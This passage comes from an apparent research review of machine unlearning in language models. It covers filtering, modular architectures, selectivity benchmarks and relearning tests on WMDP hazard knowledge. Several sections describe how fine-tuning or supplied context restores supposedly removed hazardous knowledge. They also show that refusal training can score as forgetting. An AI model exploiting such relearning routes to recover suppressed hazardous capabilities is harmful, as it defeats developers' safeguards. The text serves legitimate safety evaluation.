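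The experiment is good evidence that a model can lose one operation and keep related ones, but it does not show that a model can lose the method of long multiplication and keep the multiplication table. To test that, a researcher would need a teacher model that answers 7 × 8 correctly and fails at 23 × 14, and making one would be the difficult part. Distillation might well pass on that combination, since the student copies the teacher's failures as well as its successes.

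### Filtering the training data

A developer who is training a new model anyway can leave the unwanted text out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this on the biology topics in WMDP, using models with 6.9 billion weights. These models are far smaller than frontier models but more than 20 times the size of the arithmetic models.

The training data contained hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so a two-stage filter screened them. In the first stage, a language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, and a simple text search looked for these terms in every training document. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents scored the rest and removed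 those above a threshold. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

All the models trained on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional material. In the first phase, the list of terms alone removed 8.4% of the documents for both filtered versions. In the second phase, the list alone removed 9.4% for the "strong" version, and the list and classifier together removed 5.0% for the "weak" version.

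Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard WMDP biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that scores each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

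O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the biology text that the filter was meant to exclude. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as the best edited models in the comparison did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, an editing method that scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted text.

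They do not consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands at little extra cost. They expect the shortage of good training text to be the greater obstacle, but have not measured how much text someone would need or how good it would have to be.

### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the abstract was in the prompt, both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

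These questions test whether a model can find a fact in a passage, which is easier than following a procedure. Still, a filter that removes text about one subject leaves the model's general ability to read and use text. O'Brien and colleagues think this could benefit companies that run their own models, which could give approved users a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

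Filtering also seems to work poorly against some behaviours. Other researchers had removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of those models and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They hypothesise that filtering can stop a model from learning precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, but not from developing tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. These tendencies, in their view, require no precise knowledge.

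In the influence study by Ruis and colleagues, models seemed to learn simple mathematical methods from many documents, including pieces of code. If this is right, how well a procedure can be filtered out would depend on how widely people have written about it. A workflow for one obscure program may appear in a few hundred documents that share distinctive terms, but no list of terms would catch every document that helps a model learn long multiplication.

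### Filtering single tokens

A document filter must keep or delete a whole page. If a page on bread explains what gluten does and then gives a recipe, deleting the page removes the fact along with the procedure. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead labelled every token. In one version, the model received the unwanted tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. The other version also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never received them.

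Researchers trained a series of models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, to know biology but not medicine. For the same damage to medical ability, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did. Token filtering also became more effective as the models grew. An ordinary model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with placeholders, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology.

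This result is promising for deleting the steps on a page while keeping the facts. However, Rathi and Radford's classifier sorted tokens by subject, and the steps of a recipe have the same subject as the facts around them. A classifier for procedures would have to keep "gluten makes dough elastic", which is useful elsewhere, and remove "knead again after the first rise", which belongs to the method. It would also have to miss very little, because a model can learn from small amounts of leftover text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from short phrases quoted in English documents.

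### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Since late 2025, several groups have tried to make models that tolerate imperfect labels. They let the model train on the unwanted text, but steer what it learns there into weights that they can later remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treats each text according to its label:

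| Label | While the model reads the text | When training adjusts the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | All weights are active | Only the reserved weights change |
| Wanted | The reserved weights are off | Only the other weights change |
| None | All weights are active | All weights may change |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Most of what the model learns about the unwanted subject from unlabelled text seems to go to the reserved weights, though some could spread to the rest of the model. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, they contribute most to predicting similar text, so training adjusts them most. Shilov and colleagues measured this leak while removing Spanish from a model of 64 million weights trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After the removal,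 the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish text.

In a larger test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. At any given level of general knowledge, this model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. Restoring its biology to the level of an unfiltered model took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a strictly filtered model. After RMU, it took 50 steps. The method slowed general training by about 5% to 6%. All these results measure how well very small models predict text. Shilov and colleagues expect a model trained this way to use information from the prompt, as a filtered model does.

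Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scale the idea up. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject next to the main MLP block in every layer:

output = m₁ × E₁(h) + m₂ × E₂(h) + … + m_N × E_N(h)

Here h is the input to the layer, E₁ is the main block and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. During training, text on a subject turns on that subject's module and always updates it. In the main experiment, the text also updated the shared weights about half the time, which helps the model learn the subject but makes the separation less complete.

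One training run therefore gives a developer several versions of a model. A model with 800 million weights had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so a developer could switch off Lisp and leave the other three on. With complete labels, GRAM matched separate models trained on filtered data. In a simpler setup, its results stayed close to those of filtering for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

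When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering at removing a subject. With GRAM, the model without a module predicted text on the missing subject as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. Both figures are high because a model can predict much of any text from general knowledge of language.

The modules separate whole subjects. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one. A procedure and its component facts usually overlap because they tend to appear in the same documents.

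Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, found a way to separate knowledge without labelling each fact. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Every layer had 500 shared neurons, which were always on, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article switched on its own fixed, random selection of 100 sinks.

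A fact that appears in only one article is usually stored in that article's sinks. Training on the article also changes the shared neurons, but every other article keeps adjusting them, while each sink is active for only about one article in 80. Facts that appear in many articles are stored in the shared neurons, because training keeps reinforcing them there. When Ghosal and colleagues replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, the model lost most facts found only in the first article and kept the facts it shared with others. The result closely matched that of retraining without the article. Two editing methods damaged unique and shared facts at about the same rate.

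Removing sinks might also work for procedures. The component facts should appear in many other sources and so survive, while an unusual method from a single page should disappear with that page's sinks. A common method would be stored in the shared neurons unless the developer treated all the pages that teach it as one source. Ghosal and colleagues grouped texts this way to remove the Harry Potter books, and the removal withstood training that reversed an ordinary edit in fewer than ten steps. But they tested facts, not procedures, and a developer would still have to find nearly all of the relevant pages.

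These methods require a new model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to get the same separation in an existing one. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP block into many small "experts" and use a router to choose a few for each token. REX adds eight experts to every layer, copied from the existing experts that are used more for unwanted text than for ordinary text. During further training, unwanted text changes only the new experts, and the router learns to send such text to them. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses a light round of RMU to suppress what remains.

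In Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights, REX lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%. Putting the removed experts back raised it to 80.8%, so the knowledge had largely moved into them. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised the version without the experts to 42.8%. The same fine-tuning raised a model edited with RMU alone from 44.1% to 78.3%.

That comparison favours REX. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their model with the new experts still attached and deleted them afterwards, so the experts could absorb any knowledge the training brought back. This procedure suits a developer who wants to keep improving a model before release. The comparison does not measure how fast the knowledge would return if someone else fine-tuned the released version, which has no such experts. In some cases, deleting the experts also accounted for only part of the drop in score.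 In another model, Intern-S2, the deletion lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step then lowered it to 29.6%.

The released version of Qwen3.5 also lost general knowledge. Its MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2% before fine-tuning. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline across the three models that Jin and colleagues tested.

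## Whether the component facts survive

Unlearning tends to do most of its unintended damage to knowledge close to its target. When Jin and colleagues removed biology from their models, for example, biology and health questions accounted for most of the drop in MMLU scores. A procedure's component facts are about as close to the target as knowledge can be, so to measure selectivity, a tester needs at least two scores, one for the target and one for the knowledge closest to it, each measured before and after unlearning.

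Many studies replace the second score with a general-knowledge score, such as accuracy on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Suppose 1% of MMLU's questions were about baking, and a model lost everything it knew about baking while unlearning one recipe. The model's MMLU score would fall by at most one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise.

A retain set drawn at random has a similar weakness, because few of its examples are close to the target. Training on it does little to protect neighbouring facts, and a test on the same kind of material won't detect the loss. When *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaced a retain set of neighbouring facts with general Wiki text, the score on neighbouring facts fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with one method and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another. Both drops are small but in the expected direction.

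### Damage by distance

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measure the damage as a curve. They took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, ranked Wikipedia articles by how similar they were to each topic, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write questions about the articles, 352,961 in all. For a concept c, the loss is:

Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c)

U is accuracy on questions about the concept, θ is the original model and θ′ is the unlearned one. The ripple effect R(x) is the average of Δ, the drop in accuracy after unlearning, over all concepts at distance x from the target. If average accuracy at some distance falls from 80% to 65%, R is 15 points at that distance.

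One study tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Every method did less damage to topics further from the target, but even distant topics suffered. An earlier study of the same unlearned models, using MMLU, reported only minimal losses. Accuracy also fell much more on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about closely related topics, so a low WMDP score can exaggerate how much a model has forgotten. Part of that gap may exist because the new questions are easier. In a check on a selection of them, people got 46% to 48% right without seeing the relevant facts.

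Rinberg and colleagues want a model that unlearns a whole topic to lose much of its knowledge close to the target and little far from it. A developer who wants to remove only a procedure needs the model to keep all the component facts, which are also close to the target, so a result that meets Rinberg and colleagues' goal could still be a failure for this developer.

Text similarity is also only a rough guide to which facts a procedure uses. By this measure, the neighbours of the herbicide Agent Orange include an album called *Agent Orange* and the blood orange. A tester would do better to list the facts that the steps depend on. But the list could leave out other facts that the removal damages, since *PrivUn* (2026) reports that unlearning personal data also affects related data in ways that do not follow explicit links such as social networks.

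### Sixteen tiers around one topic

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, sort the neighbouring facts into 16 hand-checked tiers of closeness. Their benchmark, SUITE, has four topics to forget, each made up of 25 facts. One topic is the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a US space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. They ask for each fact directly, in reverse (which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds?) and indirectly, without naming Challenger. They also reword every question many times, and count a fact as known if the model gives it in answer to any version.

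Tier 0 contains other facts about the same subject, such as the year of Challenger's first flight. The next tiers cover closely related subjects, such as the shuttle Columbia, and later tiers cover other accidents and space missions. Separate questions share only a sentence pattern with the forget set ("How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100 metres?") or only a word ("How deep is Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean?").

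To find out what a coarser benchmark would miss, Peleg and colleagues built an imitation of an earlier one. Its forget set had only direct questions, and its retain set came from tiers 1 to 5. They used it to make Llama 3.2 3B forget the disaster, then tested the result with SUITE. Some of the methods are new here. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model. JensUn and its successor JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues propose, train the model to refuse. The table gives percentages for five of the six methods:

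| Method | Target facts known, direct questions | Target facts known, any question | General knowledge | Tiers 6–15 | Tiers 1–5 | Tier 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 100 | 86 | 47.6 | 36.0 | 44 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 16 | 64 | 18.8 | 13.6 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 85 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 16 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 84 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 0 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 88 | 43.2 | 36.0 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 87 | 43.2 | 32.0 | 0 |

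Every method except gradient difference left general knowledge almost unchanged, with MMLU scores within about 1.5 points of the original 58.0. On tier 0, every method lost most or all of the original score. The exact figures are rough because the tier has only 25 test questions, but the original model answered 11 correctly and no method kept more than four of those.

After RMU, the model failed every question about the neighbouring facts in tier 0, yet it could still give each fact it was supposed to forget in answer to at least one version of the question. RMU seems to have suppressed the word "Challenger", which appears in the direct questions and in tier 0 but not in the reverse or indirect questions. Peleg and colleagues found that the capitalised word triggered the suppression wherever it appeared, while "challenger" in lower case had no effect.

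The imitation benchmark would have hidden much of this, because it tests the retain set with reworded versions of the training questions. NPO appeared to raise the model's score on those questions from 27.7% to 76.5%, but the score on new questions from the same tiers fell from 36.0% to 20.8%.

Peleg and colleagues then trained the models on SUITE's own retain set, which covers tiers 0 to 10 and includes questions that share a word or a sentence pattern with the target. JensUn++ now scored 36% on tier 0, close to the original 44%, and no test question drew out a target fact. When three models were made to forget all four topics in turn, JensUn++ lowered their tier 0 scores by 2.7 to 9.4 points. The test questions were not in the training data, so the models kept facts beyond those they had been trained to retain. RMU still revealed every target fact, even with the better data.

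This is the most encouraging result so far for component facts, because it suggests that many would survive if the retain set included facts of the same kind. But a model can forget when Challenger broke apart without losing any information about the first flight, whereas a procedure uses its component facts and may be harder to separate from them. JensUn++ also trains the model to respond that it cannot verify the information, even after it has begun the correct answer. High selectivity could therefore result from well-targeted refusals alone, even if the information remains in the model.

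The neighbours at greatest risk may differ between tests. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes earlier work in which performance fell most on questions with the same sentence structure as the forget set. In the experiment with the imitation benchmark, performance fell less on such questions than on tier 0, so a tester would need to include both kinds.

### One concept, two intents

*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) pairs harmful material a model should lose with benign material it should keep. The harmful prompts and their GPT-3.5 responses come from a public collection. For each prompt, GPT-5 named an underlying concept that also has legitimate uses, then wrote a benign question and answer about that concept, similar in length and style to the harmful response. In one pair about disinformation, the harmful prompt requests a fake news story and the benign one asks how to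 recognise such stories. The benchmark has 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts, the largest being cybersecurity with 302 pairs.

Kale and Harris used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on both halves of the pairs, so that it learned the harmful responses, and then tried to remove those responses with four methods: gradient difference, RMU, SimNPO and UNDIAL. SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not need the original model for comparison. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after making the unwanted tokens less likely.

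GPT-5.4 graded answers to harmful questions for harmfulness and answers to benign questions for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. For each concept c, the contextual separation score is:

Sep(c) = Help(c) − Harm(c)

The overall score is Σ w(c) × Sep(c), where w(c) is the concept's share of all the questions. Because each concept has as many harmful questions as benign ones, the score equals average helpfulness minus average harmfulness. A model that answers every question fully scores about 0, and so does a model that answers none.

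For two of the models, Kale and Harris also trained a version only on the benign half and another on the benign half plus refusals to the harmful prompts:

| Version | Qwen 3B: harm | help | separation | Llama 8B: harm | help | separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.52 | −0.13 | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
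| Then SimNPO | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Benign half only | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Benign half and refusals | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

The model trained only on the benign half serves as an oracle, and the best unlearning method reached about half the oracle's separation. Gradient difference matched or nearly matched the oracle's low harmfulness, but only by making the model unhelpful about everything.

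RMU worked better on larger models, with separation rising from 0.26 to 0.37 to 0.53 across the three sizes of Qwen. The original models' separation also rose with size, from 0.22 to 0.27 to 0.38, which explains only part of RMU's increase. Kale and Harris did not train benign-only versions of the two larger Qwen models, so the remaining gap for them is unknown.

The model affected which concepts could be separated more than the method did. Automation was among the three best concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, and among the three worst for all four on Llama. A developer therefore cannot assume that a method that spares the right knowledge in one model will do so in another.

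Refusals can raise the separation score because the harm grader's instructions reward any abstention. A model can therefore get full credit for declining a harmful question it could still answer. The versions trained to refuse scored higher than every unlearning method, although they seem to have refused some benign questions too. Kale and Harris warn that this comparison does not show whether a model has lost an ability. They also derived the test questions from the training responses, so the scores partly measure memorisation.

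ConceptGuard measures whether a model responds differently to two uses of a concept, such as recognising a fake story and writing one. That difference matters for safety, but it is not the same as the difference between a procedure and its component facts. A model could still recognise fake stories after losing facts it needs to write them, so a high score would not show that the component facts had survived. A similar test for bread might pair a request for a recipe with a question about how to tell whether a shop's loaf is fresh, and neither would show whether the model still knows what yeast produces.

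### Outdated software calls

Two studies come closer to testing know-how, because their models write programs or answer questions about programming. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to make code models stop using outdated library calls. A call is an instruction that runs a ready-made function, such as one that measures the length of a vector. When a library's maintainers replace a function, they label the old one "deprecated", but models trained on old code keep suggesting it.

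Liu and colleagues used 145 pairs of old and new calls in eight Python libraries to collect unfinished functions from public code. They had three models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights complete each function five times, and kept a case only if the model used the old call at least once. That left more than 7,000 cases for unlearning. The retain set came from the models' completions of the same functions that did not contain the old call, so it included code closely related to the target.

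They also measured several kinds of neighbouring knowledge. One score is the share of completions that use the new call. Another is the share of the other calls in the model's original five completions that appear again after unlearning. A third compares completions of similar code that involves neither the old nor the new call, where 100 means identical to the original model's text. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, tests general ability. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder:

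| Method | Old call | New call | Other calls that reappear | Similarity on unrelated code | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 19.6 | – | – | 51.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.1 | 3.9 | 21.1 | 54.9 | 42.7 |
| Gradient difference | 5.4 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 96.3 | 51.2 |
| NPO | 13.1 | 27.4 | 36.0 | 93.0 | 53.0 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 15.8 | 0.6 |

Gradient ascent is gradient difference without the retain set. The random-label method, which trains the model to complete the code with unrelated text, removed the old call almost perfectly but destroyed nearly everything else. Gradient difference had the best balance and worked about as well on functions the model had not seen during unlearning. The resulting model used the new call more often than the original model did, probably because many retain examples contained the new call.

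A general test can miss damage here too. Gradient ascent lowered DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score only from 57.3 to 56.7. But similarity on unrelated code was only 60.3, compared with 82.8 for gradient difference, and 17.3% of the other calls reappeared. Some of these changes may be harmless, since a program can often do the same job with different calls. Liu and colleagues also give no baseline for how many calls reappear, and the original model would not repeat all of them in five fresh attempts either.

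They compared unlearning with AdaLoRA-L, which edits a model to use the new call instead of the old one. It nearly eliminated the old calls and raised the new ones to 68% on average. But only 4.5% of the other calls reappeared, and HumanEval scores fell by an average of 90% relative to the original models.

An outdated function call is usually one step in a larger task, and the model should still be able to complete that task another way after the call is removed. Removing a procedure is almost the reverse, because the model should keep the facts about each step but lose the ability to combine them. Liu and colleagues did not ask the models what a function computes or what its inputs mean, so their results cannot show whether the models kept those facts.

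### Simulated beginners

Teachers can learn a subject better by explaining it to a beginner, but a language model plays a beginner poorly because it tends to give expert answers. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, tried to create a simulated beginner through unlearning. They used 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python, divided into 22 concepts such as functions, operators and lists.

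The targets were the 16 concepts with the most questions, which left six concepts untargeted. The forget set contained 903 questions about the targets. The retain set contained 441 questions, which covered the six other concepts and about a tenth of the questions on the targets. The remaining 730 questions, all about the targets, formed the test set. To make Mistral 7B forget, it was trained towards plausible wrong answers.

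The original model answered about 85% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy fell to about 75% when Song and colleagues used the smallest forget set, a fifth of the full set, and below 50% with the two largest. Further training on the forgotten questions, or on explanations from a coaching model, recovered part of the lost accuracy. One unlearned model answered incorrectly that Python's "from" keyword hides an earlier error for security. The keyword links the two errors to help with debugging, and the model explained this correctly after coaching.

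That mistake looks like a beginner's, but the method trains the model on mistakes, so the model may have learned a false belief without losing the true one. That would be a poor result for a developer who wants the remaining facts to be reliable. Song and colleagues also give no separate score for the six concepts the model was supposed to keep. The fall in accuracy shows that unlearning weakened the targets, but not whether it also weakened those six.

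Their abstract describes the unlearned models as more like novices than models that are only prompted to act like novices. However, the results compare the unlearned models only with the original model, and the limitations section leaves a comparison with prompting to future work. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) uses prompting to try to suppress a whole family of school skills. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so any component facts would remain in the model along with the skills.

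### What forgetting costs

Peleg and colleagues' search for good settings shows the trade-off within a single method. They used gradient difference to make Llama 3.2 3B forget the Challenger disaster, with SUITE's detailed retain set, and varied only the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Target facts known (%) | Retained questions correct (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100 | 51.1 | 58.0 |
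| 0.0000003 | 40 | 45.8 | 57.4 |
| 0.0000004 | 8 | 43.8 | 57.0 |
| 0.0000005 | 0 | 41.4 | 56.6 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 39.7 | 55.7 |

At the first rate that removed every target fact, the model lost 9.7 points on the retained questions but only 1.4 on MMLU, so a developer who looked only at MMLU would have little reason to stop early. Doubling the rate could not improve forgetting, because every target fact was already gone, and it lowered the score on the retained questions by another 1.7 points.

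Giving the retain set more weight raises the retained score but removes fewer of the target facts. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, doubling its weight raised the retained score from 41.4% to 45.2% and left one of the 25 target facts accessible. With five times the weight, the retained score rose to 47.4%, but the model still knew 60% of the target facts.

The damage to neighbouring facts also depends on the method. At its chosen settings, JensUn++ removed all the target facts, and the edited model still answered 50.5% of the retained questions correctly, almost as many as the original model. So a model can forget all the target facts without much damage to neighbouring ones, at least when the targets are a small set of historical facts and refusing counts as forgetting.

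### The missing test

No published test appears to check whether a model that has forgotten a procedure still knows that procedure's component facts. The arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues kept addition, but its forget set included the multiplication facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) comes close in form, because its questions follow six patterns of inference, such as concluding q from p and "if p, then q". These patterns connect premises to a conclusion, but they contain no ordered actions or decisions about what to do next.

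Limited evidence suggests that a model can keep facts after losing the connection between them. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), unlearned models sometimes accepted both a statement and the reason for it, but wrongly denied that the reason explained the statement. A developer removing a procedure would want a similar result, although here it was an unwanted side effect. An explanatory link between two claims is also simpler than a sequence of steps.

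*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) deliberately removes some supporting facts so that the model cannot use them to infer the target again. A test of selectivity therefore has to specify in advance which facts should remain.

For long multiplication, a tester would score products such as 58 × 67 separately from component facts such as 7 × 8. The questions about the facts should include new wordings and everyday uses, such as the price of eight stamps at seven pence each. The two scores have to be read together, because a model that has lost 7 × 8 will probably get 58 × 67 wrong even if it still has the whole method.

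## How easily a removed skill returns with training

An unlearned model that fails at 58 × 67 but still knows that 7 × 8 is 56 may still hold most of the multiplication method in its weights. Researchers can test for this by relearning, which means training the unlearned model a little further. A skill that is still partly there may return quickly, much as an adult who has forgotten a childhood language may pick it up again faster than a beginner.

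A retraining experiment can test whether the ability was still in the weights and how easily someone could restore it from any source. A developer who publishes a model's weights cares about both questions, but only the first distinguishes suppression from removal.

### What the extra training contains

The simplest test is to train the model on the forgotten material itself. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) describe an unlearning method that raises the uncertainty of a model's answers and stops once that uncertainty is high enough. The unlearning held up well when they rephrased questions about invented authors or used other prompts to draw out the answers. It held up less well when they trained the models on the original forget data. They suspect the method does just enough to erase the answers, leaving no safety margin.

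Some of the material was bound to return because the training data contained the answers. Interpreting the result therefore requires comparing it with an oracle given the same training, as in the arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that without a reliable baseline, one cannot tell whether a given number of training steps is few or many. Some methods also aim to slow further training, so a skill that returns slowly can appear to have been removed.

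Researchers can train the model on part of the forgotten material and test it on the rest, so that training doesn't teach it the test answers. If training on some forgotten facts brings back others that nobody could guess from the first group, the model must have kept something about them.

Training on unrelated data teaches the model even less about the removed material. A model cannot learn history from arithmetic problems, so any history knowledge that returns was probably there already. If nothing returns, the result is harder to interpret, because the training may not have affected whatever was hiding the answers. Unrelated training can also repair general damage from unlearning, which raises the model's scores on everything.

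### The held-out test

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, a model trained on the world's text would have slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights afterwards contain no clue as to which year is right:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the original weights and U is the unlearning method. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition makes sense only for answers that are practically impossible to guess.

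Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that do not help anyone guess one another.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Divide the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and train the unlearned model on T.
4. Test it on V.

Unlearning covered both groups, so training on T may undo whatever hides V. It should not teach the model V.

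They mainly used Llama 3 8B, with three sets of facts from its original training: the years of major 20th-century events, MMLU questions from different subject areas, and WMDP questions. They filtered WMDP first, because some of its questions test skills and others draw on the same information. In each run, they trained on 628 questions and held out 157. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, at strengths that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained material. They report:

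recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after training on T / accuracy of the original model on V after the same training

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods and all three sets. This slightly overstates the recovery, because the questions were multiple choice. A model that knew nothing would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 31% if the original model scored 80%. A rate of 88% would then mean a score of about 70%. That is just over four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score, which is still most of the knowledge. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, the model did well on the forgotten years after the test.

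Two checks with invented birthdays support the method. In the first, a model that had never seen the birthdays was trained on some of them, and its best score on the others was 31.2%, not far above guessing. So learning some birthdays does not reveal the rest. The second check used a model that was certain to have kept the information, because it learned the birthdays in the first half of its layers and unlearned them only in the second half. Unlearning lowered its accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining it on some of the birthdays raised its accuracy on the others to 83%.

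After ordinary unlearning of the invented birthdays, however, the recovery rate was high only for RMU. It was below 35% for the other two methods, which is roughly what guessing would produce. In an earlier version of the data, where some names had two birthdays, the invented birthdays had seemed recoverable as well. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. Tests on invented facts may therefore make an unlearning method look more effective than it is.

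The test also cannot show that the facts are gone. If the model answers V well, the facts were still there, but if it answers badly, they may still be there and hidden separately, so that uncovering one does not help uncover the others.

### Adding an oracle

Researchers can train an oracle for invented facts, but not for real ones. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, did this with TOFU, the collection of invented authors. They made a small Llama model forget 5% of the authors, retrained it on half of those and tested it on the other half. They gave the same training to an oracle that had never seen any of the forgotten authors.

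The paper's own method, SHIFT, tries to estimate what the oracle would predict. It moves the weights part of the way back to their values before fine-tuning, trains briefly on the retain set, and records how the predictions for the forgotten authors change. It then trains the model towards an exaggerated version of that change. After the relearning test, the SHIFT model was within 0.008 of the oracle on the paper's distance measure, 2.4 times closer than the next-best method. For the RMU model, a score for how readily it reproduces the original answers rose from 0.029 to 0.195 after the same test.

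The oracle is the right comparison because anything it gains from training is ordinary learning. But SHIFT needs a copy of the model from before it learned the unwanted material, and such a copy rarely exists for knowledge from the original training. The model also learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning, the setting that Deeb and Roger found too favourable.

### JensUn

The most impressive resistance on real facts comes from JensUn, the refusal-training method that Peleg and colleagues later extended. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, train a model to answer "No idea" to questions from the forget set and to keep its original predictions elsewhere. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

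JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

The new loss differs most from an ordinary KL loss at the start of training. If the model gives the target word a probability q, the gradient has size 2(1 − q) with the KL loss and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) with the new loss. At q = 0.001, these are about 2 and 0.007. The new loss therefore changes the model gently at first, while the KL loss makes large early changes that damage the model's other abilities.

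The forget set has 100 questions about five historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials. A fact counts as known if the model gives it in answer to any of many versions of the question, and the original model knew 76%. Singh and colleagues then trained the unlearned models either on general-knowledge questions about other subjects or on the retain set, which covers related events. The table gives the percentage of target facts known:

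| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated questions | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| KL loss | 2 | 43 | 51 |
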